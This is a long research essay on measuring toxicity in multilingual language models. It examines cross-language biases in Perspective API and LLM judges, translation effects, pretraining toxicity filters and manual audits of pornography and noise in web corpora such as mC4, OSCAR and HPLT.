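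Translation software might have dropped swear words, making the English versions milder. The Italian results are evidence against this, since translating the Italian texts with the same software hardly changed their scores. The researchers also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English and report similar results, with the German versions scoring higher. Lost swear words can't easily explain that difference, because both versions had been through the software.

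*Toxic Bias* also reports that the error is larger for more toxic tweets, based on a correlation of 0.9 between the German score and the difference from English. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when nearly all the English scores are close to zero, the difference almost equals the German score, and the two will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

The third dataset contains the summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German. German again scored significantly higher, and the spikes reappeared. Summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese had no spikes. The paper doesn't state the size of the German–English difference, and with so many texts even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The Wikipedia test shows that the problem extends beyond Twitter, but only the tweets provide a usable estimate of its size.

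If the scorer made the same error of 0.085 on German model output, the error would raise the high-tier average in PolygloToxicityPrompts by at most 0.014, because German is one of at least six languages in that tier. Removing it would widen GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap between the low and high tiers from 0.019 to about 0.033. This rough estimate leaves out any error in scoring Indonesian, which is probably the only language in the low tier. Neither *Toxic Bias* nor Pozzobon and colleagues tested Indonesian.

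### Portuguese scores higher on average, but not for every sentence

Pozzobon and colleagues ran a smaller check on 50 clearly toxic English sentences from a hate-speech dataset. They translated them into five languages with Google Translate and confirmed by hand that the Portuguese versions were correct. Average scores were higher in German and Portuguese, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. If the scorer were equally likely to rate either version higher, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. The direction of the error is fairly clear, but 50 sentences are too few to measure its size precisely.

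Individual sentences can score very differently in English and Portuguese, even though the average difference is small. "Why are gay people always so bitter?" scored 0.43 in English and 0.69 in Portuguese, while "Who cares what Chinese think?" scored 0.40 in English and only 0.13 in Portuguese. Of the ten examples the researchers print, six score higher in Portuguese and four in English. The differences range from 0.22 to 0.46 but nearly cancel out, averaging about 0.04. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Portuguese score would correct the average but leave many individual scores badly wrong.

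### How a fixed offset changes the results

Even a simple scoring error can affect the usual metrics. Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations in each of two languages, and the texts are equally toxic in both. The scorer rates language A correctly but adds 0.085 to the score of every text in language B.

| Number of texts | Score in language A | Score in language B |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.05 | 0.135 |
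| 150 | 0.25 | 0.335 |
| 70 | 0.35 | 0.435 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.535 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.835 |

Average toxicity is 0.140 in A and 0.225 in B. The share of texts that score 0.5 or more doubles from 4% to 8%, because the 40 texts that score 0.45 in A cross the threshold in B. With ten independent continuations per prompt, the probability that at least one scores 0.5 or more is $1-0.96^{10}=0.34$ in A and $1-0.92^{10}=0.57$ in B. A reader would conclude that the model is much more toxic in B, though the texts are equally rude.

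The size of this effect depends on how many texts score just below the threshold. With an offset of 0.04, none of the texts at 0.45 would reach 0.5, so the share would stay at 4% even though the average would rise. Average toxicity is easier to interpret because a fixed offset always changes it by exactly that amount.

### The scorer also chose the prompts

The prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts come from different web pages in each language, and only their toxicity scores, which also come from Perspective API, make them comparable. If the API scores German 0.085 too high, a German page that scored 0.55 should have scored 0.465. The German prompts would then be milder than English prompts with the same scores, and models that echo their input would write milder German, which the API would also score too high. The two errors would partly cancel, but the published results can't show by how much.

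Conversely, in a language where the scorer misses insults, it classifies abusive pages as harmless. The model continues those pages in the same tone, and the scorer misses the abuse again. Hartmann and colleagues call this kind of test circular because it uses the same tool to set the standard and to grade against it.

The Aya-101 test on harmless prompts has a version of this problem, because the team discarded every prompt that Perspective API scored as toxic. A scorer that overestimates the toxicity of German text would remove more German prompts and leave a milder set. German and Portuguese output still scored highest, so the most likely explanation is an error in their separate classifier.

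### Machine translation makes toxic prompts milder

To see what machine translation does to toxic text, Pozzobon and colleagues translated 1,000 toxic English comments into other languages. Toxicity scores fell in every language except Portuguese. When they translated the comments back into English, the scores fell further for most languages, though not for Russian. The originals and the back-translations are both in English, so the scorer treating languages differently can't explain why the back-translations score lower, and translation itself seems to remove some of the toxicity.

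The machine-translated prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts are therefore probably milder than the texts they came from, which would make models look less toxic in the nine languages that include them. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the scores of originals and translations, but this doesn't rule out milder translations, because a correlation stays the same if every translation's score drops by an equal amount.

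Even good translations can change a model's score. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) tested ten open models for social stereotypes in English and seven other languages. The average stereotype score was lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language, and faithful translations lowered it nearly as much as flawed ones. Kumar also reworded the English items to measure how much scores vary within one language. The drop clearly exceeded this variation only in Hindi, Korean and Swahili. Studies of toxicity could use the same check, since a gap between two languages means little if rewording the English prompts changes the score just as much.

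### Longer answers have more room for toxicity

In PolygloToxicityPrompts, the average answer was 96 characters long for BLOOMZ 560M and 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A longer text has more chances to include an insult. If each stretch of 100 characters had an independent 1% chance of containing one, a 500-character answer would have a 4.9% chance. But the scorer gives one score to the whole text, so a long, polite answer with a single insult might score lower than the insult would on its own.

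Hartmann and colleagues report that the API also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation does not mention. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average answer was longer than that, so the API did not score all of its output and would have missed any insult past the limit.

Length can also distort a comparison of languages within one model. Jain and colleagues stopped each continuation after 512 tokens, but a token covers much less text in some languages than in others. Pozzobon and colleagues translated 10,000 non-toxic comments, and with the tokeniser of mGPT, a multilingual base model, the English versions took 382,000 tokens and the Hindi versions 1.02 million. At that rate, 512 tokens of Hindi hold about as much content as 190 tokens of English. The scorer's limit is in characters instead, and 501 characters of Chinese hold far more than 501 characters of German. Cutting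 all answers to about the same amount of content before scoring would remove much of this problem.

### Why the smallest languages are hardly measured

PolygloToxicityPrompts covers exactly the languages that Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists as supported by Perspective API, apart from Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Pozzobon and colleagues also list Perspective API support as one of their criteria for choosing languages. Neither study covers languages with very little data, such as Zulu or Irish, so researchers have hardly tested whether the claim that toxicity rises as data becomes scarcer holds for such languages.

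Other classifiers cover more languages, but developers still need labelled text to check them. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) lists one classifier, trained on Jigsaw's comment data, that supports 102 languages, but the ten human-labelled benchmarks the paper collects cover only 17. A classifier can still score text in a language it hasn't been tested on, but its error rate in that language is unknown.

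Translating the text into English and scoring the translation is one way to avoid this problem. It worked better than classifying the original text in 13 of the 16 languages that *Translate, then Detect* evaluated. But it relies on good translation software, which small languages often lack, and results from Pozzobon and colleagues suggest it would miss some abuse.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports toxicity results for 207 of them. Its scorer, OmniTOX, first rates professionally written, harmless sentences in each language. The developers subtract this baseline from later scores and set the threshold so that it wrongly flags about 5% of harmless text. In the constructed example above, this method would remove the offset of 0.085. It would not correct for insults that the scorer fails to recognise, because the baseline sentences contain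 none. The paper measures only the toxicity that translation adds to a text, not the toxicity of a chatbot's own answers.

### What is replacing Perspective API

As of October 2026, people who already have access to the API can still use it. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and is not helping users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a fixed reference for old studies but doesn't help researchers score a new model's output.

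No single replacement does the same job. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers only seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard let researchers write their own definition of harmful content, which makes results hard to compare unless everyone uses the same wording. Dan and colleagues list several newer multilingual classifiers, including PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard. These mostly check text against a safety policy, so a rude but otherwise harmless answer may pass. Dan and colleagues also warn that toxicity classifiers can wrongly flag dialects and miss slang in languages with little data.

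Researchers increasingly use a language model to grade the output instead. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested whether such judges treat languages equally. They gave eight evaluators pairs of questions and answers in English, along with professional translations into 22 other languages. Four of the evaluators were general language models that rated each answer from 1 to 5, and four were reward models.

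The language models rated the same content about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew than in Italian, French or Spanish. The reward models also gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of -0.81). With one passing score for every language, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. For example, one reward model scored the same poor answer to a loaded question about free speech at -4.51 in English, a fail, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, a pass. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, two models from 2025, showed the same pattern.

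We can't tell from this which way a judge would err on toxicity. If judges are lenient in languages they know less well, they will understate toxicity there and hide a real gap. But Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to give higher numbers when they are less certain. That tendency looks like leniency on a quality scale, but on a toxicity scale it could make these languages look more toxic than they are. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with toxicity ratings to find out.

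A separate threshold for each language would reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues object that attackers can get around this by mixing languages, but that matters little in a test of ordinary use, where researchers know which language they are scoring. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) also recommends checking each language separately, because thresholds validated only in English give less reliable decisions in lower-resource languages without warning.

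### Which comparisons are still reliable?

Comparing toxicity scores in the same language before and after a change, such as safety tuning, is much more reliable than comparing scores between two languages, because many scorer errors affect both the before and after scores. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that judges usually picked the better of two answers within a language, often more than 90% of the time, even when their scores were on different scales in different languages.

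How much of the scorer's error cancels out depends on how the reduction in toxicity is calculated. Suppose tuning lowers average toxicity from 0.20 to 0.10 in two languages, but the scorer adds 0.085 to the average in one of them. The measured average in that language falls from 0.285 to 0.185. The drop is still 0.10, but the percentage reduction is 35% instead of 50%, so tuning seems to have worked less well. If the scorer instead rates the language 40% too high, the average falls from 0.28 to 0.14. The percentage is then correct, but the drop of 0.14 is too large. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage reduction within each language, which cancels the error when the scorer inflates scores by a fixed percentage but not when it adds a fixed amount. Studies should report both the drop and the percentage, since a difference between languages that appears in only one of them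 may come from the scorer.

The scorer also has to stay the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring with a later version cut the number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts by 49% and changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. Researchers should therefore score the output from before and after tuning at the same time, and check that tuning hasn't changed the length of the answers.

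To compare toxicity levels between languages, researchers would also need native speakers to label a sample of the output in each language. They could then estimate how much toxic text the scorer misses and how much harmless text it flags.

The finding that tuning helped Italian less than a group of four languages including English holds up fairly well by these standards. In all three pairs of models that Jain and colleagues compared, Italian toxicity fell by less in both points and percent. Neither a fixed offset nor a fixed percentage error in the scorer would produce both results alone. A mixture of the two errors could explain the Llama 2 results, where toxicity fell about nine-tenths as much in Italian as in the other languages. But the same mixture should have produced a similar ratio for Mistral 7B, where toxicity fell less than half as much in Italian.

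## Do pretraining filters built for English leave more toxic text in other languages?

Developers filter some languages much less thoroughly than English, but there is little evidence that this makes model output more toxic in those languages. Czech fits the filtering explanation least well, because models write highly toxic continuations in Czech even though toxic pages are extremely rare in the Czech part of mC4, a multilingual web collection that Google built for pretraining. However, only one of the multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared is known to have learned its Czech from mC4, so this result weakens the explanation but does not refute it.

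### How the three kinds of filter work

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, sort most toxicity filters into three kinds: lists of web addresses, lists of words, and classifiers.

A web-address filter compares the address of each page with a list of unwanted sites and drops every match, without examining the text. FineWeb, an open web collection, and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 were both filtered this way. The method works in any language, provided that someone has listed the unwanted sites in that language. It can remove a lot of pornography, but it leaves in an abusive comment under a newspaper article because the newspaper isn't on the list.

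The word filter for C4, an English collection, removed any page that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". The filter for ROOTS, the multilingual collection behind the BLOOM models, removed only texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam. A novel with a single swear word or a long comment thread with a single insult would fail the C4 filter but pass the ROOTS filter.

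To use a word filter in a new language, developers need a list from people who know how its speakers swear, and a way of matching words that suits the language. In Czech, "idiot" becomes "idiote" when addressing someone and "idioti" in the plural, so a filter that looks only for the dictionary form misses both. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the filter has to search for strings of characters, which may also appear inside harmless words. Arnett and colleagues found the available lists of offensive words inadequate, even though they worked mostly with Western European languages. Word filters also remove harmless text. In one collection of historical newspapers, the researchers found many uses of "bitch", all referring to dogs or other animals.

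A classifier takes more work to build. People or a language model first label a sample of texts as toxic or harmless. The developer trains the classifier on those labels, uses it to score every page, and drops the pages with the highest scores. For *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA built their own classifier because Perspective API's rate limits made it impractical to score billions of web pages. They trained it on 320,000 examples from two Jigsaw datasets, and its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective API's on 50,000 web pages.

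Jigsaw's comments are in English. A developer who wanted an equally good filter for Hindi would have to label Hindi comments, translate the English ones, or hope that a classifier trained on the English comments also works on Hindi. Parmar and colleagues collected web text in 52 languages other than English, but they ran most of their experiments on English. To remove low-quality pages, they also used rules taken from C4 and from Gopher, a DeepMind model trained mostly on English text.

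### Word lists work poorly in German, Hindi and Amharic

Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, indirectly tested word lists in nine languages. They wanted to rewrite vulgar sentences politely, and the simplest method they tried was to delete every word on a list of vulgar terms. They scored the results from 0 to 1, based on whether a classifier judged the new sentence harmless, how much of the meaning survived, and how closely the wording matched a human rewrite.

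An unchanged sentence already earns some points because it keeps its meaning and much of its wording. The last column below therefore shows how far deleting the listed words closed the gap in score between the unchanged sentence and the human rewrite.

| Language | Unchanged | Listed words deleted | Human rewrite | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.069 | 0.175 | 0.201 | 80% |
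| English | 0.061 | 0.447 | 0.711 | 59% |
| Arabic | 0.294 | 0.456 | 0.695 | 40% |
| Ukrainian | 0.032 | 0.328 | 0.790 | 39% |
| Spanish | 0.090 | 0.319 | 0.709 | 37% |
| Russian | 0.048 | 0.255 | 0.732 | 30% |
| Hindi | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.298 | 27% |
| German | 0.287 | 0.362 | 0.733 | 17% |
| Amharic | 0.217 | 0.270 | 0.601 | 14% |

The Chinese figure is hard to interpret because even the human rewrites scored only 0.201. Among the other languages, the method worked best in English and worst in Amharic and German. German has far more text and labelled data than Amharic, so the amount of data alone does not determine the quality of a word list.

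The lists probably missed many of the offensive words in German and Amharic. Deletion itself seems to suit these languages, since human rewriters removed toxic phrases outright more often in German (44%), Amharic (45%) and Hindi (47%) than in English (27%).

Some insults are also unsuitable for a blocklist because they have ordinary uses. In the Amharic sentences, the most frequent toxic words included those for "dog", "devil" and "trash", and in Hindi they included "pigs". Blocking the Amharic word for "dog" would remove pages about dogs. Abusive German sentences often used political terms for refugees and the press that also appear in ordinary news reports.

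This is still only a rough guide to how well pretraining filters work. A filter can remove a page after finding one listed word, whereas the rewriting method has to find every offensive word in a sentence. A list with many gaps might therefore work reasonably well as a filter. But the researchers chose sentences with vulgar or profane language, which word lists catch most easily.

### Which collections have filters in several languages?

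Some collections have filters for languages other than English. The word lists for mC4 came from the same source as C4's list, and that source covers a number of other languages. ROOTS was multilingual from the start. Two more recent projects have used classifiers in several languages.

The first is Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, largely books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. Arnett and colleagues built a classifier for it called Celadon. They had Llama 3.1 label two million passages in nine languages, after checking its labels against 15 passages that people had labelled. English and French each made up a quarter of the passages, while Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin made up only 5% each. They then trained Celadon on about 640,000 of these labels. Celadon takes five minutes to score 100,000 passages, compared with almost three and a half hours for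 Llama.

Celadon scores each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice: by race or origin, by gender or sexuality, by religion, and by disability. The labelling ignored slurs and offensive words so that the classifier would detect implicit prejudice without reacting to particular terms. "You are an idiot" is toxic by Perspective API's definition but fits none of the five categories, so a filter based on these labels could keep a page of insults. It could also remove a report about a battle, because Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence. In Celadon's training data, 36% of passages had a violence score above zero.

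Because public-domain text is scarce, Arnett and colleagues rewrite or label the passages Celadon flags instead of simply deleting them. If a passage's five scores add up to 7 or more, a language model rewrites it without the toxic content. Milder passages stay in with a content warning. Nobody in this project has shown how these choices affect a model's output.

The developers of the second project, the open Swiss model Apertus, trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages: English, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese. The Common Corpus labels cover all of these except Chinese, and also cover Latin. For Chinese, the developers added a set of comments labelled for toxicity related to sexuality. They seem to have chosen languages for which labelled data already existed.

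Because toxic examples were scarce, the developers counted a passage as toxic if it scored above zero in any category, so mild descriptions of violence counted too. They then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

The training data included 1,811 languages, and this filter covered very few of them. *Apertus* explains that the amount of web text drops quickly in smaller languages, so the developers applied no quality or toxicity filter beyond the 20 languages with the most data. Czech, Hindi and Indonesian had no toxicity classifier of their own. English was not the most strictly filtered language, though, because the developers exempted two large collections of English educational pages from the toxicity filter. They considered the selection for educational content strict enough.

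It is understandable to leave languages with little text unfiltered. Parmar and colleagues had 889 billion tokens of English web text and 2.6 billion tokens of Hindi. Filtering out 5% of the English text hardly matters when there is more than a model can use, but the same percentage loss would shrink an already small Hindi collection.

### What removing 5% in each language equalises

Removing the same share of text from every language can leave different proportions of toxic text behind. In the constructed example below, each language starts with 1,000 pages and the developer removes the 50 with the highest scores.

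| Language | Toxic pages at the start | Toxic pages among the 50 removed | Toxic share of the remaining 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: few toxic pages, perfect classifier | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| B: many toxic pages, perfect classifier | 120 | 50 | 7.4% |
| C: few toxic pages, weak classifier | 20 | 8 | 1.3% |

In language A, the filter removes all the toxic pages and 30 harmless ones. In language B, it removes only toxic pages but leaves 70 of them. Language C starts with as many toxic pages as A, but 12 remain after filtering because its classifier ranks them too low.

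Removing a fixed share of pages in each language is a sensible choice when classifier scores aren't comparable between languages. If a classifier scores every German page too high by the same amount, a fixed threshold removes too many German pages, while removing the top 5% avoids this because the error doesn't change the order of the pages. To leave similar amounts of toxic text in each language, developers would also have to estimate how much there was before filtering and how much of it the classifier finds, which requires native speakers to label a random sample of pages.

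### Czech has very little toxic text in mC4 but highly toxic output

Jain and colleagues searched mC4 for toxic pages and found a rate below 0.01% among five million samples in Arabic, Czech, Dutch, French, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Polish and Swedish. In GPT-2's English training text, 4.3% of documents were toxic, a rate at least 400 times as high, although the two studies used different versions of the toxicity scorer.

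Czech and Indonesian had lower toxicity rates than English and the seven other languages in the benchmark. So the filter doesn't appear to have left more toxic text in either language than in English, and if anything it left less.

If toxic training text drove the differences between languages, models should write the most toxic text in the languages with higher rates. The four languages that stood out in the results of Jain and colleagues don't follow this pattern:

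| | Toxicity rate in mC4 below 0.01% | Higher toxicity rate in mC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most toxic output | Czech | Hindi |
| The least toxic output | Dutch | Russian |

Hindi and Dutch fit the prediction, while Czech and Russian contradict it. Four languages are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but they show no sign of a strong one.

The low toxicity rate in mC4's Czech text is directly relevant only to Aya-101, which was built from mT5, a model Google pretrained on mC4. BLOOMZ is based on BLOOM, which was trained on ROOTS instead, and Czech is not one of BLOOM's 46 languages. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

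BLOOMZ's continuations in Czech were highly toxic, even though its developers did not deliberately include any Czech web pages in pretraining. A few may have slipped in, but a large amount of unfiltered Czech abuse can't be the explanation. The model could have repeated insults from the prompt or carried over what it had learned in other languages.

The models may well be repeating toxicity from their prompts, since about half of the Czech prompts come from toxic documents. If the researchers spread their machine translations evenly over the nine languages, about 60% of those toxic documents were translations. Much of the Czech result may therefore show how models continue translated abuse. But translation can't be the whole explanation, because Dutch is also one of the nine languages and had some of the least toxic output.

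Perspective API might also have missed toxic pages in mC4. Jigsaw pretrained the API's main model partly on mC4, so this part of the training data contained few Czech insults, and the model may fail to detect some of them. If so, the true toxicity rate is higher than 0.01%. However, a scorer that misses Czech insults on web pages should also miss them in model output, which makes the high scores for Czech output even harder to explain.

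Even a low rate can leave a substantial amount of toxic text. Parmar and colleagues collected 7.2 billion tokens of Czech, and 0.01% of that would be about 720,000 tokens, which could be enough for a model to learn common insults. Filtering may still be useful, but the low rate of toxic pages in mC4 doesn't guarantee harmless output.

### Base models show no clear advantage for English

Before tuning, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B were slightly less toxic in Italian than in the group of languages that includes English. If pretraining filters removed toxic text more effectively in English, these base models should have been less toxic in English.

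Base models built for a single language also show no sign that English models start out less toxic because of better filtering. On prompts in their own languages, average toxicity was 0.249 for the Russian model ruGPT-3.5, 0.311 for the Japanese model Swallow 7B, and 0.328 for the English model Pythia 6.9B. They differ in size and training data, and the prompts come from different pages, so the models' ranking is not very informative.

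We also don't know how thoroughly the developers filtered each language. *Apertus* points out that developers who release a model's weights often reveal little about its training data beyond the number of tokens. If Mistral's developers filtered English and Italian equally well, or didn't filter either, the comparison would not test the theory.

### What filtering does to model output

Gehman and colleagues showed that training text affects the toxicity of GPT-2's English output, but they did this by further training an existing model. Their experiments therefore didn't test the effect of a pretraining filter, which changes what a model learns from the beginning.

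In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained English models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and The Pile. Removing toxic documents made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising toxicity and at some other tasks.

Parmar and colleagues suggest why such filters can harm a model's abilities. They classified web pages by subject and quality, and found that pages on sensitive subjects such as war and protest had the third-highest share of high-quality documents. Most of these pages were news articles, and many also scored as toxic. A filter that removes them takes away useful, well-written text along with the abuse, which would be a greater loss in a language with little text.

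Some toxic text may even be useful if developers plan to detoxify the model later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained small English models on different mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. As the share of 4chan posts rose, the base models wrote more toxic text, but their internal activations also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. The researchers could then steer those activations away from toxicity as the models wrote, with less damage to their other abilities. After steering, models trained on some toxic text offered a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than models trained only on clean text.

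If the same holds in other languages, the effect of a missing filter depends on how well developers detoxify the model after pretraining. With effective detoxification, a model could produce less toxic output in a language whose pretraining text was unfiltered than in one whose text was carefully filtered. Without detoxification, the unfiltered text would make the output more toxic. The experiment used only small models and English text, so it is too early to recommend deliberately leaving toxic text in Hindi or Czech collections.

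None of these experiments compared a model's output in a filtered language with its output in an unfiltered one. Arnett and colleagues noted in 2024 that there had been only limited research on how filters affect a model's behaviour, even leaving language aside. Researchers could test the effect of a missing filter directly by training two small models on the same mixture of English and Czech, filtering both languages for the first model and only English for the second. If the second model wrote more toxic Czech, the missing filter would be responsible. Most errors in scoring toxicity would cancel out because both sets of output would be in Czech.

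Apertus allows a cheaper but weaker test. Its developers have released the base models, and they trained a toxicity classifier for Polish but not for Czech, a related language with similar resources. Researchers could measure how much more toxic Apertus is in Czech than in Polish and compare this gap with the gap in a base model whose developers filtered neither language. A larger gap in Apertus would suggest that the Polish filter helped. If the gap were no larger, the reason might be that the classifier was trained to detect prejudice and violence rather than ordinary rudeness.

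## Is web text in smaller languages more toxic, or only noisier?

Web text in smaller languages is noisier on average, but manual audits don't show that it generally contains more abuse or pornography. In OSCAR, a large collection with almost no filtering, auditors found pornography mainly in the largest languages. Other collections contain a lot of pornography labeled as small-language text, though some of it isn't in those languages.

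Noise and toxicity are different problems in web text, though researchers often merge them. Noisy text is of poor quality, such as pages in the wrong language, bad machine translation, menus, and sentence fragments. Toxic text contains abuse. A Hindi page of menu items is noisy but harmless, and a well-edited Hindi column can still insult its readers. Training on noisy text might teach a model to write clumsy Hindi, but only toxic text gives it insults to repeat. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mC4 data for lower-resource languages as much noisier than the English data, which is a claim about quality rather than toxicity.

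Pornography is harder to classify as toxic or merely noisy, because it can be explicit without being rude to anyone. Still, many of the documents that Perspective API scored as toxic for PolygloToxicityPrompts were pornographic. Most audits count pornography but not insults, so they measure only part of the toxicity in web text.

### An audit of 205 samples from five collections

The claim about noise comes from *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021). For that study, 51 volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages read around 100 lines per language from five web collections. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix pair sentences with their translations, mainly for training translation software. OSCAR and mC4 contain ordinary text in one language at a time, which is closer to what language models learn from. The volunteers marked whether each line was usable and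 flagged offensive or pornographic content.

The researchers averaged the results in two ways. The first average weights every language equally, so the many small languages dominate it. The second weights languages by how much text they have, so English and a few others dominate. If text in small languages contained more pornography, the first average should be higher.

| Collection | Usable, equal weights | Usable, weighted by size | Pornographic, equal weights | Pornographic, weighted by size |
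|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 5.30% | 2.86% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 0.63% | 0.33% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | 0.48% | 1.63% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | 0.36% | 0.08% |

In all five collections, the usable share is lower when languages are weighted equally, so the claim about noise is well supported. Less than half the text was usable in 87 of the 205 samples, including 15 with none. The auditors deliberately included the smallest languages in each collection, so these averages don't describe a random selection of languages.

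Pornography does not follow this pattern. ParaCrawl's average comes mostly from Russian (6%) and Catalan (5%), and its ten smallest samples had none, so the average does not show that small languages have more pornography, even though it seems to. Text that the volunteers flagged as offensive was rare everywhere, at no more than 0.2% on either average.

OSCAR is the most informative of the five because its builders removed duplicates and sorted the text by language but applied no other filter. The volunteers found pornographic lines in all six of the largest languages they checked, from 1% in English and Chinese to 5% in French. Among the 45 smaller languages, only Telugu had any. Some of the samples from these smaller languages contained just a few lines, but 20 had about 100 or more.

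In samples from mC4, 5 of 198 Hindi lines (2.5%) and 0 of 99 English lines were pornographic, even though mC4's builders had already removed pages containing listed words. This fits the highly toxic continuations that Aya-101 wrote in Hindi, since that model's pretraining text came from mC4. But the difference could be due to chance. If the five pornographic lines had been distributed at random across the two samples, all five would have been Hindi about 13% of the time. The Swedish rate was nearly as high as the Hindi rate, at 2%.

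### Pornography under the wrong language label

CCAligned has the highest shares of pornography, with more than 10% of the sample in at least nine languages, including Oromo (24%), Wolof (18%) and Latvian (14%). The 15 smallest samples had none, so even here the share doesn't rise steadily as languages get smaller.

The Wolof sample contained no usable sentence pairs, and in 95% of the pairs at least one side wasn't language at all. Very little of the sample's pornography can therefore have been readable Wolof. The likely cause is the language identifier, the program that sorts web pages by language. Suppose a crawl contains a billion English pages and 10,000 Wolof pages, and the identifier mistakes one English page in 100,000 for Wolof. It will add 10,000 English pages to the Wolof collection, making it half English.

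*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a collection covering more than 1,000 languages. Before the final cleaning step, text from a larger related language sometimes made up over 90% of a small language's data. The researchers reduced this by looking for words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere.

Mislabelled text is a poor explanation for toxicity in the small language itself. A model learns from the text rather than its label, so English pornography labelled as Wolof mostly teaches it to produce pornography in English. The label can still matter, because developers often repeat the data for small languages to make up for its scarcity. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) allowed up to ten passes over any language's data when training translation models. A model could therefore see a mislabelled page in a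 small collection up to ten times, though any extra toxicity should appear mainly in the page's actual language.

### Later audits find little pornography in most languages

Kudugunta and colleagues also audited their own collection. Two of them read 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they didn't speak, and reported pornography as a problem in only 10. This check is coarse, because if 5% of a language's documents were pornographic, a sample of 20 would contain none about 36% of the time.

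Some of the worst cases were Indian languages written in Latin letters. The auditors described the romanised Hindi text as half pornography and the romanised Marathi as mostly pornography, but found only "some" in Hindi in its usual script. CCAligned shows a similar contrast, with 5% in romanised Telugu and 1% in Telugu script. This could affect people who type Hindi in Latin letters when they chat, but we can't check this with PolygloToxicityPrompts, because it leaves out Hinglish.

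Large languages can have the same problem. The Mandarin data contained so much pornography that Kudugunta and colleagues wrote a list of strings to filter it out. This filter removed 17% of the Mandarin documents and 56% of the data by file size. It must have removed some harmless pages too, since the list includes "xoxo" and "ae86", which is also the name of a Toyota, but Mandarin has plenty of text.

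Two more recent audits come from HPLT, a European project that builds open text collections. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, checked 22 languages and found that pornography made up about 0–3% of documents in most of them. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, had native or fluent speakers check a newer version in 23 languages, with an average of 348 documents each. These are some of their 95% confidence intervals:

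| Language | Pornographic | Unnatural text | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0–2% | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Russian | 0–1% | 2–5% | 0–1% |
| Hindi | 0–1% | 1–6% | 0–4% |
| Czech | 0–1% | 24–30% | 0–1% |
| Finnish | 2–4% | 7–11% | 0% |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 2–7% | 2–7% | 0–3% |
| Yoruba | 0–3% | 0–5% | 4–11% |
| Bosnian | 0% | 3–8% | 66–75% |

Noise and pornography don't always occur together. Most of the Bosnian documents were really Serbian, but the checkers found no pornography among them. Norwegian and Finnish had the most pornography of the languages in the table, and neither is especially short of web text.

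Web text in Hindi and Czech had no more pornography than web text in Russian, though the models that Jain and colleagues tested produced some of their most toxic text in Hindi and Czech and some of their least toxic in Russian. Czech does stand out for unnatural text, such as keyword lists and obvious machine translation. But one Czech annotator labeled 34% of documents unnatural and another only 1%, so the true figure is much less certain than the interval suggests.

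These shares describe text after cleaning. Burchell and colleagues removed pages from websites on a list of adult sites, and the newer collection builds on the same process. None of the models that Jain and colleagues tested was trained on either HPLT collection, since both appeared later.

### How noisy text could lead to toxic output

Spam is one possible source of toxicity, since a small language's collection may fill up with mislabelled spam, some of it pornographic. The audits confirm the presence of such spam for a few languages, but they don't test whether a model trained on it produces more toxicity.

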